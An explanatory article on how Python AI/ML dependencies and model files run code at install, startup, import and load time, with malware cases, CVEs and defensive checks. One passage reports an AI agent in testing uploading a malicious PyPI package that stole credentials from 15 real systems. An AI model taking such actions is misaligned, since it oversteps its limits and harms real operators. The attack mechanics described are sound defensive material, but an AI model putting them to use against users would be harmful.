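# Supply-chain risk from AI and machine-learning dependencies that execute code on import

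## When Python runs code from a package

Developers write most AI software in Python, and Python programs usually use packages, which are bundles of code that other people have written and published and that use further packages themselves. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* defines a supply-chain attack as one that reaches its victim through a component the victim already trusts, such as a dependency or the token that publishes it. Malicious code in a Python package can run several times, with full access to the developer's files, even if the developer installs the package and never calls any of its functions.

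Most packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry to which anyone can upload. A 2014 message in the *pip* thread on Python-Dev, the mailing list of Python's core developers, described PyPI's promise that someone who requests a given version of a package should get the file its author published, not one an attacker swapped in on the way. That promise does not cover what the author put in the file. PyPI has also grown faster than its staff. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Bernát Gábor's Recap of the 2026 Python Packaging Summit*, Mike Fiedler reported there that new projects were being created at 3.1 times the 2024 rate and upload volume had risen 3.5-fold, while PyPI had one funded full-time safety engineer.

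Take an ordinary project. A developer wants to sort customer emails by topic with a freely available model, and types `pip install torch transformers`. Here pip is Python's standard installer, torch is the machine-learning library PyTorch, and transformers is a library from the company Hugging Face for running published models. The developer named two packages, but pip fetches many more, because transformers needs huggingface-hub, tokenizers and numpy, among others, and some of those have needs of their own. Packages that arrive this way are transitive dependencies. Then the developer runs a three-line script:

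```python
from transformers import pipeline
classify = pipeline("text-classification", model="some-lab/email-topics")
print(classify("Where is my parcel?"))
```

Between the install command and the printed answer, a stranger's code can run at four moments:

1. At installation, if any package in the tree arrives as source that pip must build first. Building runs the package's own build code.
2. When the interpreter starts. Python reads certain small files in its packages directory at every start, and a package can leave a file there that makes Python run code (a startup hook).
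3. At import. The script's first line runs the top-level code of transformers and of whatever transformers imports in turn.
4. When the model loads. Some model files are in pickle, Python's built-in object format, whose files can call functions as Python reads them, and some model repositories come with Python code of their own.

### Installation

PyPI carries packages in two formats, and the format determines whether installation runs code from the package. A wheel is a ZIP archive that contains, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats*, "exactly the files that need to be copied". The same guide's *Binary distribution format* divides wheel installation into two phases. The installer first unpacks the archive into `site-packages`, the directory where Python keeps installed packages. It then moves scripts, headers and data files to their final places and compiles the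 Python files to bytecode without running them. A wheel contains no `setup.py`, the traditional build script, so the installer has nothing to execute.

A source distribution is an archive of source code that pip must turn into a wheel before installing. To do this, pip calls a build backend, a program that the archive specifies. In older packages, the build instructions are in `setup.py`, an ordinary Python program that can run any code. *PEP 427*, the 2013 proposal that introduced wheels, already described source packages as "running arbitrary code to build-and-install", though the criticism there was about speed.

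Newer packages use `pyproject.toml`, a plain configuration file. The file doesn't run code itself, but it specifies which build backend pip runs, and the standard allows a package to include its own. Pip's "build isolation" gives the build a separate set of packages, but the build can still access the user's files and network.

*Python Package Installation Attacks*, by the security company Veracode, demonstrates the effect with a harmless test. The test used a copy of certifi, a widely used package, renamed certify, with two lines added to `setup.py` to write "Malware could have run here" to a temporary file. Installing the package created the file, but pip showed only its usual progress messages and reported a successful installation.

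The same thing can happen when a cautious user runs `pip download` to look at a package before installing it. Pip needs each package's list of dependencies to know what else to fetch, and for many source distributions it can get that list reliably only by starting a build. In *Python packaging*, zahlman gives the same warning about dry runs and recommends downloading an untrusted source archive from the PyPI website instead. Newer standards let packages publish the list in fixed form, but older packages remain. Veracode notes that an attacker needs only one source-only package anywhere in the dependency tree. Even a wheel that runs no code itself can pull in such a package.

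pip has a switch against this, `--only-binary :all:`, which refuses source distributions altogether. It is off by default, and the pip documentation's *Secure installs* is frank that a default installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". The big AI libraries are not the obstacle to turning it on. PyTorch, TensorFlow, jaxlib and Ray upload wheels only, according to pypackaging-native, a reference site on packaging compiled code, because their builds are so complex. The trouble usually comes from some small package further down, or from a platform for which nobody has built a wheel.

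A recent pip bug was an exception to the rule that installing a wheel doesn't run its code. Larson (2026) explained in *pip self-update functionality can import newly installed modules after wheel installation* that versions of pip before 26.1 checked for a newer pip after installing wheels. That check imported modules with well-known names, which pip had delayed importing so that it would start faster. If a newly installed wheel contained a module with one of those names, the check could import the wheel's code moments after installation. The fix moves the check to before the installation.

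In a real case from July 2026, a package named after Airflow, a tool companies use to schedule data and machine-learning jobs, ran code at install time. The package, ml-core-airflow-auth, posed as a handler of login tokens. According to *MAL-2026-10919* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, it contained a trivial visible stub and about 3,300 lines of unrelated code disguised as telemetry. The only file the entry lists is a source distribution, whose `setup.py` replaced the normal install command with one that also copied a startup hook, `telemetry.pth`, into `site-packages`. From then on, every Python process on the machine started the hidden code in the background, even if the process had nothing to do with Airflow.

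Two analyses in the OSV entry differ on how much harm the listed version, 0.0.1, could do. Amazon's scanning service describes code that sends the machine's name, operating system, Python version and processor count to an address that the operator can change. An independent analyst, kam193, found that this telemetry was a cover for downloading and running a malicious program, but that versions numbered 0.0.1 in this campaign were "disarmed" because they lacked a configuration that later updates supply. If kam193 is right, a victim who tested 0.0.1 would have seen little wrong with it. OSV's *MAL-2026-10754* (2026) records that a related package, airflow-provider-spirit, installed a hook with the same file name.

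The attacker could have done this without `setup.py`. A wheel can include a `.pth` file, which pip would copy into place without running any of the package's code. Refusing source distributions blocks code that runs during installation, but not code that runs at the other three moments.

### What an import does

When Python reaches a line such as `import mailtools.clean`, it goes through a fixed sequence, which the Python documentation's *The import system* describes in detail:

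1. Python looks for the name in `sys.modules`, a table of every module that the process has already imported. If the name is there, Python hands back the existing module and runs nothing.
2. If the name has a dot in it, Python imports the parent first. For a regular package that means running the file `__init__.py` in the package's directory.
3. Python searches for the module: among those built into the interpreter, then along a list of directories that starts with the script's own and normally ends with `site-packages`.
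4. It creates an empty module object and enters it in `sys.modules`. This happens before any of the module's code runs, so that two modules which import each other do not loop forever.
5. It runs the module's file from the first line to the last. Whatever the file defines along the way becomes the content of the module.

Three small files make the order visible.

```python
# mailtools/__init__.py
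print("mailtools/__init__.py runs")

# mailtools/clean.py
print("clean.py: first line")

def strip_signature(text):
    print("strip_signature was called")
    return text

print("clean.py: last line")

# main.py
print("main.py starts")
from mailtools.clean import strip_signature
import mailtools.clean
print("main.py ends")
```

Running `python main.py` prints:

```
main.py starts
mailtools/__init__.py runs
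clean.py: first line
clean.py: last line
main.py ends
```

Python ran two whole files to import one function into `main.py`, but it never ran the function itself. The second import printed nothing because the module was already in `sys.modules`.

Because of that table, import-time code runs only once per process, but a training job spread over eight graphics processors typically starts eight Python processes, and each runs the imports afresh. If a module raises an error halfway through, Python removes that module from the table, but the lines before the error have already run, and any modules it successfully imported stay loaded. AI libraries often wrap an optional dependency in a `try` block and carry on if the import fails, but this doesn't undo anything the dependency's code did before the error. Defenders can also run package code unintentionally in step 2 by calling the standard function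 `importlib.util.find_spec`. People use it to check whether a module is present without importing it, but it imports the parent when the name has a dot in it.

Python modules can also be compiled code written in languages such as C and C++, as much of PyTorch and numpy is. These extension modules arrive in the wheel as shared libraries (`.so` files on Linux, DLLs on Windows). To import one, Python has the operating system load the library into the running process, then calls an initialisation function in it whose name, by convention, begins with `PyInit_`. For security purposes, this is equivalent to running a Python file from top to bottom, but the code is much harder to review because the wheel contains machine code and, as the Python Packaging User Guide notes, does not include the C source.

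Python works this way by design. A C compiler processes function definitions before the program starts, whereas Python's `def` and `class` are statements that create a function or class when they run. Importing `strip_signature` from `clean.py` therefore requires running `clean.py`. Even a file that seems to contain only definitions does some work when it runs, because Python evaluates the default values of function arguments and executes class bodies as it reaches them. Many libraries depend on code running at import. For example, plugins often register themselves with a central list when they are imported, so an interpreter that forbade such side effects would break a lot of legitimate software.

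Malicious code at the top level of a module therefore runs on import, even if the program never calls any of the package's functions. In ordinary vulnerability management, teams often check whether their program calls the faulty function and give the fix a low priority if it does not. That is sensible for an accidental bug in a function, but not for malicious code that runs on import.

Attackers can also make the same code run at both installation and import. The package mlflow-ui, which appeared in July 2026, impersonated MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), both its `setup.py` and its `__init__.py` ran a file that collected the machine's environment variables, sent them away, then downloaded and ran more code. Refusing source distributions would have stopped this package, since the files OSV lists are source archives. Blocking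 only the installation script would not have been enough, because importing the package would still have run the file.

### Harder cases

Python runs a module's top-level code the first time a process imports it, which is called import-time execution. In several common situations, it is hard to tell whether an import has taken place.

Python programmers often annotate functions with the types of their arguments, and they import classes just to name them in these annotations. An ordinary import at the top of the file still runs the whole module. Careful authors avoid this by putting such imports under `if TYPE_CHECKING:`, a condition that type-checking tools treat as true but that is false when the program runs, so Python skips the import.

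Test discovery runs code from packages. The popular test tool pytest finds tests by importing the test files, so even listing the tests executes those files and whatever they import. Sphinx, the usual documentation generator, has an extension that also imports a project's modules, to read the descriptions inside them. When a documentation job does this on the build runner, the machine that automatically tests, builds and publishes the project, it executes the top-level code of every dependency it reaches, on the same machine as any secrets the runner holds.

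In a notebook, a package's code can keep running after the package is uninstalled. Data scientists tend to work in notebooks backed by a kernel, a single Python process that may stay alive for days. The Python documentation's *Modules* explains that each module is imported once per interpreter session, and that anyone who changes a module has to restart the interpreter or reload the module explicitly. Uninstalling a bad package from within a notebook therefore removes its files but leaves the loaded module in memory, along with any background task it has started. Installing a clean version over it also leaves the old module loaded. Restarting the kernel ends the process but starts a new interpreter, which would again run any startup hook left in `site-packages`.

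Lazy imports are the newest case. Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, lets a programmer write `lazy import json` or put `lazy` in front of a `from ... import` line. Python then creates a placeholder and loads the module only when the program first uses the name. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025) proposed the feature for speed and put the saving in start-up time for command-line tools at 50 to 70 percent. This suggests that a typical short run never needs much of the code it imports.

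Lazy imports improve security slightly. If the email script imported transformers lazily and the developer ran it only to see its help text, no code from transformers would run. Once the script uses `pipeline`, the entire module runs, as it would with an ordinary import. Galindo Salgado and colleagues stress that lazy imports change only when something happens. An import marked `lazy` and used only in annotations may never run, unless other code inspects the annotations, as data-validation libraries routinely do.

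The `lazy` keyword also applies only to the import statement it marks. When a lazily imported module loads, it still runs its own ordinary imports immediately. Python 3.15 has a global mode, `all`, that makes imports lazy throughout a program, but it exempts star imports and imports inside `try` blocks, and calls to `importlib.import_module()` stay immediate. Imports in `.pth` files also stay immediate, so lazy imports don't protect against startup hooks.

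Deferring an import can also create a security risk, because Python delays the search for the module too. If an installer defers an import, installs a package, and only then uses the deferred name, Python may load a module from the new package instead of the intended one. Galindo Salgado and colleagues warned the makers of installation tools about this in October 2025. Larson announced a similar bug in pip the following April, though it came from pip's own hand-written deferral, not the new keyword. Galindo Salgado and colleagues had proposed a mode for such tools, called `none`, that would have forced every import to happen immediately. The Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15* lists only `all` and `normal`, so an installer has to import what it needs before installing anything or set a filter that exempts particular modules.

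### Why AI projects are exposed

Everything so far applies to any Python program, but AI projects are at greater risk, mainly because of how people build them and where they run them. Their dependency trees are deep. The three-line email script depends on packages from many separate teams, any one of which could lose control of its package. AI developers also upgrade often, because libraries that connect to commercial models change whenever the providers add a model or a feature. Developers who want the new model install the new release, sometimes on the day it appears. Each upgrade could run code that nobody has reviewed.

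A developer who works with AI models usually has a model provider's key on the machine, often cloud credentials for renting graphics processors, and perhaps a publishing token, a stored secret that allows uploads to PyPI. Many people keep these in environment variables, which any code in the process can read without special permission. Real Python identifies the same two weaknesses, code that runs at installation or start-up and keys that code can access, and either would matter much less without the other.

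The mlflow-ui package gives a rough idea of how quickly a malicious package can reach real systems and run on them. OSV's entry attributes it to an Anthropic AI agent working in a misconfigured test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes what appears to be the same incident, without naming the package. It reports that the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, believing it was in a simulation. The package was available for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new Python packages to scan them for malware. The code took credentials from that machine and used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

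## Code that runs every time Python starts

The `telemetry.pth` file that the fake Airflow package left behind worked because of `site`, a standard module that Python imports automatically at startup, before it runs the user's program. According to the Python documentation's *site*, the module finds the `site-packages` directories, adds them to `sys.path` (the list of directories Python searches for modules), and then reads any configuration files there.

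A file ending in `.pth`, called a path configuration file, is a text file that normally lists one directory per line. Python adds each directory that exists to `sys.path`, so a project can keep its modules somewhere other than `site-packages`. But if a line starts with `import` followed by a space or tab, Python passes the whole line to `exec()`, the function that runs a string as Python code. A harmless example has one line of each kind:

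```
/home/ana/shared_modules
import sys; print("startup hook ran", file=sys.stderr)
```

With this file in `site-packages`, the command `python -c "print('hello')"` prints "startup hook ran" and then "hello". The `import` line can do more than load a module. Python allows several statements on one line, separated by semicolons, so a single line can hold a whole program.

Python has run `import` lines in `.pth` files since 2001. The documentation for version 2.0 describes these files only as lists of paths. Martin v. Löwis (2001), in *Extending startup code*, then proposed running the `import` lines to help people who wrote codecs, which convert text between encodings such as those for Japanese. A codec has to register itself before a program can use it, and at the time a system administrator had to arrange that by hand. Less than two years later, Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, wrote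 that nobody remembered why the special case existed, except that v. Löwis had once wanted it. In *Zip import and sys.path manipulation*, v. Löwis (2002) replied that it let a package run code at startup "by just installing a file", and that a package of Korean codecs already did so. Attackers now use the feature because it gives them the same convenience.

### sitecustomize.py and usercustomize.py

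After processing the configuration files, `site` tries to import `sitecustomize` and then `usercustomize`. If either doesn't exist, Python continues without a message. An administrator usually writes `sitecustomize` to set something up for everyone on a machine (Ubuntu's loads its crash reporter), and `usercustomize` is for a single user. Both are ordinary modules and can contain any code.

Python looks for the modules `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize` in every directory on `sys.path`, including any listed in the environment variable `PYTHONPATH`. It reads `.pth` files only in the directories where packages are installed. Someone who can set `PYTHONPATH` for a job can therefore make that job run a `sitecustomize.py` without changing the installed packages.

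### Which processes run the code

A startup hook runs whenever Python starts in the environment, so a transitive dependency's hook runs even if no program ever imports that dependency. The developer with the email script would trigger it by running pytest, downloading a model with Hugging Face's `hf` command, or running a scheduled Python job unrelated to email. Even `pip uninstall` starts Python, so the hook runs again before pip removes anything.

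Startup code also runs in child Python processes. Snyk's *poisoned security scanner backdooring litellm* describes how the hook in one compromised LiteLLM release started a new Python process, which ran the hook and started another, until the machine ran out of memory.

How far a hook reaches depends on which directory holds it:

- In a virtual environment, which is a project's private set of packages, the hook affects only processes that use that environment's Python. Virtual environments ignore the system's packages and the user's own by default. If the environment's `pyvenv.cfg` file sets `include-system-site-packages` to true, Python also processes the system's hooks.
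- In the system interpreter's packages directory, it affects everyone who uses that interpreter, including any operating-system tools written in Python.
- In the user's own packages directory (on Linux, usually under `~/.local/lib`), it affects that user's processes outside virtual environments, for the matching Python version.

Several command-line options limit what Python loads at startup, but only `-S` turns off all of these hooks:

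| Option | Hooks in the main `site-packages` | Hooks in the user's own packages directory | `sitecustomize.py` found through `PYTHONPATH` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-E` | run | run | does not run |
| `-s` | run | do not run | runs |
| `-I` | run | do not run | does not run |
| `-S` | do not run | do not run | does not run |

The `-E` option makes Python ignore its environment variables, including `PYTHONNOUSERSITE`, which turns off the user's packages directory. Adding `-E` can therefore turn that directory's hooks back on. The `-I` option, called isolated mode, combines `-E` and `-s` and keeps the script's own directory off the search path, but it doesn't stop a malicious `.pth` file in the main `site-packages` from running.

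The `-S` option stops Python from running `site` at startup, but it also leaves `site-packages` off the search path, so `import transformers` would normally fail. The option suits maintenance scripts that need only the standard library. A program started with `-S` can still run the hooks by calling `site.main()`. It also has to pass `-S` to any Python processes it starts, or they will run `site` at startup.

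### Why Python kept the feature

Min RK asked Python's developers to stop `.pth` files from executing code (*disable executing code in .pth files*, 2015), and they rejected the request. The question came up again in 2018 and, more urgently, after the LiteLLM attack in March 2026. One obstacle is that several respectable tools rely on `.pth` files to run code.

Editable installs are the most common case. They let developers change a project's source and see the effect without reinstalling it. Often a `.pth` file with a plain directory line is enough. But meson-python, which builds packages containing compiled code, doesn't keep the files in a layout that Python can import directly. Its developer explained in the *Idea* thread on the Python forum that it needs its own import finder, which is code that tells Python where each module is. According to the thread's opening post, the build tool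 setuptools uses a `.pth` file to make old installation scripts follow newer packaging standards.

Coverage.py measures which lines of a program its tests execute. Some tests start more Python processes, and Coverage.py has to be running in those before their first line. Its maintainer wrote in the *PEP 829* discussion that an environment variable naming a module to import at startup would work just as well, and would let the project avoid shipping "a suspicious .pth file". Monitoring agents also have to load at startup. The launchers for Datadog and OpenTelemetry, which record how programs perform in production, put a directory with their own `sitecustomize.py` on `PYTHONPATH`. Python ignores `PYTHONPATH` when run with `-E` or `-I`, so either option turns the monitoring off.

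Python developers disagreed about whether removal would be worth breaking existing software. Dower (2019), in *Deprecate and remove pth files*, argued that `.pth` code serves only packages that want to change a program's behaviour without asking the user, and that other mechanisms cover its other uses. After the LiteLLM attack, ffy00, in *Development log*, opposed removal because it would break a lot of software and do little for security. ffy00 has the stronger argument about security in general, since a malicious package that can write to `site-packages` could alter another package's `__init__.py` instead. But removal would help when someone installs a malicious package and never imports it.

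### PEP 829 step by step

*PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed a compromise that left directory lines in `.pth` files and moved startup code to a new kind of file ending in `.start`. Python accepted the proposal on 24 April 2026, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*, and Python 3.15 introduced the new files in October.

Each line of a `.start` file is an entry point of the form `pkg.mod:callable`, which names a module and, after the colon, a function in it. A file called `demo.start` might contain:

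```
demo.startup:announce
```

At startup, Python imports the module `demo.startup` and calls its function `announce` with no arguments. The colon and the function name are compulsory. The source code of Python's `site` module shows the full order:

1. Python reads the `.pth` files in each packages directory in alphabetical order. It notes their directories and `import` lines but doesn't act on them yet.
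2. It reads that directory's `.start` files in the same way and notes their entry points.
3. When it has read every packages directory, it adds the noted directories to `sys.path`.
4. It runs the `import` lines, except those in a `.pth` file that has a `.start` file of the same name beside it. If `demo.start` exists, Python ignores the `import` lines in `demo.pth`, even if `demo.start` is empty.
5. It calls the entry points. If one is listed twice, Python calls it twice, and if one fails, Python prints the error and goes on to the next.
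6. It tries to import `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize`.

In Python 3.15, 3.16 and 3.17, the old `import` lines are deprecated but still run unless there is a matching `.start` file. Python shows the deprecation message only when run with `-v`, the verbose option. Versions 3.18 and 3.19 will ignore the lines silently, and 3.20 will ignore them and print a warning. If Python keeps to its yearly October releases, the lines will stop working in October 2029 and the warning will first appear in 2031.

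In Warsaw's April draft, the warning started as soon as the lines stopped working. In the *PEP 829* discussion, Warsaw explained that the two silent years are for packages that support both old and new versions of Python. Those packages have to ship both kinds of file, and their users could do nothing about the warnings. Python 3.14 and earlier will keep running the old lines, so the same package can run different code on different versions of Python, and a reviewer has to read both files.

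### What the reform improves

Warsaw concedes in *PEP 829* that a malicious package can still run any code through an entry point. The Python Steering Council, the elected group that decides on changes to the language, accepted the proposal but asked Warsaw to acknowledge explicitly that it does not change the threat of an installed package running code at startup. Warsaw still expects the proposal to make auditing easier, narrow the mechanism and provide a place to add controls later.

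Auditing should get easier, mostly from Python 3.18 onwards, when administrators will be able to tell from filenames alone where startup code comes from, because `.pth` files will only be able to add directories. Until then, they still have to open each `.pth` file. One participant in the *PEP 829* discussion questioned whether even the later change would help much. A published wheel has little use for a `.pth` file that only adds directories, since paths differ between machines, so a reviewer can already assume that any `.pth` file in a wheel runs code. Another participant replied that such files do make sense in private software installed on machines with a known layout. The new format is simpler for people who write scanners. One contributor preferred looking for a type of file to working out exactly what Python accepts as an `import` line.

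The mechanism is narrower in one respect, because an entry point has a short, fixed form, while an `import` line can hold thousands of characters of disguised code. But the module that the entry point names can contain anything. Importing it also runs its top-level code and its package's `__init__.py`, so a reviewer who reads only the function named in the entry point can miss malicious code.

Warsaw adds that Python's audit hooks, which notify monitoring code of events such as imports, can observe entry points as Python loads them. This could help an organisation that already uses such hooks, but the monitoring code has to be in place before `site` runs, so a hook added by the user's Python program would be too late.

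Python 3.15 does not check the entry points against a list of approved packages. A later version could, because Python now reads all the files before acting on them, but Warsaw left the design to a future proposal. The *Idea* thread suggests putting the control in the installer instead, so that users would have to agree before a package could install a startup file. That would stop a wheel with a `.pth` file, but users would also have to refuse source distributions to stop a package like the fake Airflow one.

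Python 3.15 still imports `sitecustomize.py` and `usercustomize.py`, and PEP 829's deprecation timetable doesn't apply to them. Dower pointed out in 2019 that packages can't add themselves to an existing `sitecustomize.py` when they are installed. That is true of an ordinary wheel installation, but a wheel can include its own `sitecustomize.py`, and pip will put it in `site-packages`, where Python looks for it. An administrator who checks only for `.pth` and `.start` files would miss it.

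### Listing the startup files in an environment

The search for startup hooks shouldn't start Python in the usual way, because that would run them. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends a search for `.pth` files that contain code, but its command begins by calling Python to ask where `site-packages` is. On an infected machine, that call would set off the hook. On Linux or macOS, an administrator can do the search with shell tools alone:

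```sh
SP=/path/to/env/lib/python3.15/site-packages

# every file that can affect startup, with its size and date
find "$SP" -maxdepth 1 \( -name '*.pth' -o -name '*.start' \
    -o -name '*customize*' \) -exec ls -ld {} +

# .pth files that contain the word "import"
find "$SP" -maxdepth 1 -name '*.pth' -exec grep -la import {} +
```

The search is limited to the top level of the directory because `site` reads configuration files only there. This also avoids false alarms from PyTorch model weights, which users often save as `.pth` files. The administrator should repeat the search in the system and user packages directories, and look for the two `customize` modules in any directory that `PYTHONPATH` or a `.pth` file adds to the import path.

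Most environments have only a few of these files, so an administrator can read them all. Common harmless ones include `distutils-precedence.pth` from setuptools and files whose names start with `__editable__`, but an attacker can copy a name, so the contents matter more. For a `.start` file, the administrator also has to read the module that each line names.

Checking which package installed the hook also helps. Each installed package normally has a `.dist-info` directory with a `RECORD` file that lists the files the installer added. If no `RECORD` lists the hook, something other than a normal installation probably created it, and `pip uninstall` won't remove it. A listed hook may still be malicious, since a malicious wheel's files also appear in its `RECORD`.

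On Python 3.15, an administrator can disable the code in a suspicious `.pth` file and still keep the file as evidence by creating an empty `.start` file of the same name beside it. This has no effect on older versions of Python or on hooks that are already running. Starting Python 3.15 with `-v` prints each `import` line and entry point as Python reaches it, but also executes it, so this is safe only in a disposable copy of the environment with no keys or network access.

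## Model files that run code when loaded

The second line of the email script loads a model called `some-lab/email-topics` from Hugging Face's model hub, a site where anyone can publish trained models. Most of the download consists of weights, which are numbers produced by training and can't run as code. To rebuild the model, transformers also needs the shape of each table of weights, the layer it belongs to, and sometimes the calculation that layer performs. Some file formats store this information as instructions for Python to carry out, and some model repositories store it as Python code. Either way, the model's author can run code on the machine that loads it (load-time execution).

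### How pickle works

Pickle is the format attackers use most in model files. Python objects vary too much to fit a fixed layout, so a pickle file contains the steps for rebuilding an object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that follows these steps as a small virtual machine. It reads instructions called opcodes one at a time, and each one adds working values to the top of a stack or removes them.

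Many opcodes push data, such as a string or a number, onto the stack. Others look up a function or class by name, importing its module if necessary, and push it. The `REDUCE` opcode takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result. A file can name any function in the standard library or in an installed package, including functions that run shell commands.

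Pickle has legitimate uses for these calls. A class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns the function that will rebuild the object and the arguments to give it. A class that holds weights, for example, can return a function that reads them back into memory. The harmless class below returns `print`:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return print, ("hello",)

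data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
result = pickle.loads(data)
print(result)
```

Running this prints "hello" and then "None". The saved data doesn't mention `Greeting`, so it would have the same effect on a machine that doesn't have the class. Apart from some bookkeeping, it contains seven instructions:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|
| push the string `'builtins'` | `'builtins'` |
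| push the string `'print'` | `'builtins'`, `'print'` |
| `STACK_GLOBAL`: take both names and look up the function | the function `print` |
| push the string `'hello'` | the function `print`, `'hello'` |
| `TUPLE1`: wrap the top value as a list of arguments | the function `print`, `('hello',)` |
| `REDUCE`: call the function (**"hello" appears on the screen**) | `None`, the value that `print` returns |
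| `STOP`: hand the top value to the program | empty |

The program receives an object only at `STOP`, after the call has happened, so checking then whether the object is a proper model is too late. Catching errors doesn't help either. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described a test with a pickle file that wrote a short text file to disk. Its researchers inserted one stray instruction just before `STOP`, which made loading fail with an error, but the text file still appeared.

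A pickle file can also return an object that runs the attacker's code only when the program uses it, for example to make a prediction. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, loaded and ran models while recording their requests to the operating system. Of the 41 malicious models they found, 22 acted during loading and 19 only during use, so a model that loads without incident may still be malicious.

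Reviewers can use Python's standard `pickletools` module to list a pickle file's instructions without running them. They can't treat every function call as a sign of an attack, because PyTorch rebuilds each weight tensor by calling a function, so they need to know which functions belong there. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default allowed only functions on an approved list when loading a file.

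### Where pickle is hidden

People who download models rarely see a file ending in `.pkl`, because the common machine-learning libraries put pickle inside formats of their own:

- **PyTorch checkpoints** usually end in `.pt`, `.pth`, `.bin` or `.ckpt`. Most are ZIP archives that hold the raw numbers in separate files, plus a pickle file with the instructions for assembling them. Older ones are tar archives or plain pickle.
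- **scikit-learn models**, which people use for tasks such as predicting prices from a spreadsheet, are usually pickle files or joblib files. The joblib library adds compression and faster handling of large arrays, but it uses pickle underneath.
- **NumPy arrays** in `.npy` and `.npz` files normally contain plain numbers. If an array holds arbitrary Python objects, NumPy pickles them, and it refuses to read them back unless the program sets `allow_pickle=True`.

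A file's extension is not a reliable guide to its format. Ali and Case note that a `.bin` file may be a ZIP archive containing pickle, a bare pickle file or a model in another PyTorch format. Their 41 malicious models included 19 plain pickle files, nine PyTorch files, seven joblib files and four NumPy files. A team that banned `.pkl` downloads would still have let through many of the models in other formats.

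### Keras Lambda layers

Keras, a library for building neural networks, can save a whole model to a file. For a standard layer, the file needs only a name and some settings. A Lambda layer wraps a Python function that the model's author wrote, and the file stores that function as bytecode, the compiled form of Python code. When Keras loads the model, it turns the bytecode back into a function and may call it while connecting the layers. Otherwise, the function runs when the model makes a prediction.

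Keras's `load_model` is supposed to refuse Lambda code unless the caller sets `safe_mode=False`. But CVE-2025-9905, a vulnerability from September 2025, made Keras 3 ignore the setting when it read files in the older `.h5` format, so it ran the Lambda code even if the caller had explicitly asked for safe mode. Keras 3.11.3 fixed this.

CVE-2025-1550, from March 2025, affected the newer `.keras` format. The archive's configuration file could name a Python function outside Keras, and Keras would call it while loading the model, even with safe mode on and no Lambda layer present. Keras 3.9 fixed the flaw.

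Lambda layers are less of a problem for people who load models through transformers. According to JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published in early 2024, transformers loaded only the weights of TensorFlow and Keras models, so it did not rebuild their layers from the file.

### Python files from a model repository

Researchers who invent a new kind of layer can't describe it with the settings that the transformers library already supports, so many publish Python files alongside the weights, with names such as `modeling_*.py` or `configuration_*.py`. The DeepSeek-R1 repository, for example, includes such a file. If the caller permits it, transformers downloads and imports these files, which runs all their top-level code.

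In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), Siddiq, Romel and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74 percent. The monthly number of new repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025. All 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub, another collection of models, needed custom code.

The caller permits the repository's code to run by passing `trust_remote_code=True`, or `trust_repo=True` for PyTorch Hub. This covers whatever code the repository contains at the time of the call. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker could take over a trusted publisher's account and add harmful code to an established model. Someone who had read and trusted the old code would then run the new code too, unless they had set transformers to use a fixed revision of the repository.

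In three cases since December 2025, researchers showed that code could run even though the caller had refused permission. *CVE-2025-66448*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), concerns vLLM, a program that serves language models to many users. Before version 0.11.1, vLLM's support for one Nvidia vision model fetched and ran Python from any repository named in the model's configuration file, even with `trust_remote_code=False`.

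Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a more serious flaw in transformers itself. The library had gained a feature that downloads faster code from Hugging Face for parts of a model. An internal setting in a model's configuration file could trigger this download, and transformers would import the code without checking `trust_remote_code`. In Pluto Security's demonstration, an ordinary loading call played a YouTube video on the victim's computer.

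According to Pluto Security, the affected versions of transformers, 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, had about 232 million downloads before version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw on 4 March 2026. Actual exposure was much smaller, because the attack also needed the optional `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, including repeated automatic installations. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly transformers downloads. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, so the simple fix is to upgrade to 5.3.0 or later.

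OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records a flaw in how transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. The model's configuration file could set its own value for `trust_remote_code`, and transformers used that value instead of the caller's when it loaded a nested part of the model. An attacker could therefore allow remote code to run even if the caller had disallowed it.

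In all three cases, the attack started in a configuration file, which many reviewers would treat as harmless text. Searching a company's code for `trust_remote_code=True` wouldn't have found any of these attacks.

### Chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that separate the messages and identify who wrote each one. The markers differ between models, so publishers include a chat template, a short program that arranges the messages and markers in the right order. Publishers write these templates in Jinja, a language web developers use to fill in pages. An inference library, the software that runs the model, executes the template each time it prepares a conversation.

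An ordinary Jinja expression can start from a harmless value and reach Python functions that run commands. Jinja has a sandbox that blocks this, and the transformers library uses it. The user isn't asked for consent, so protection depends on whether each library's developers turned the sandbox on.

llama-cpp-python, a popular library for running models on personal computers, used to process templates from model files without a sandbox. A malicious template could therefore run any Python code on the user's machine, a vulnerability disclosed in May 2024 as CVE-2024-34359. Version 0.2.72 fixed the problem by adding a sandbox.

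These templates came inside GGUF files, a format that Ali and Case class as "weight-only". But a GGUF file also contains text that another program may evaluate, so its safety depends partly on that program. The malicious code would have run when the library prepared the first chat message, shortly after loading, so a test that only loaded the file would have missed it.

### Attacks and demonstrations on model hubs

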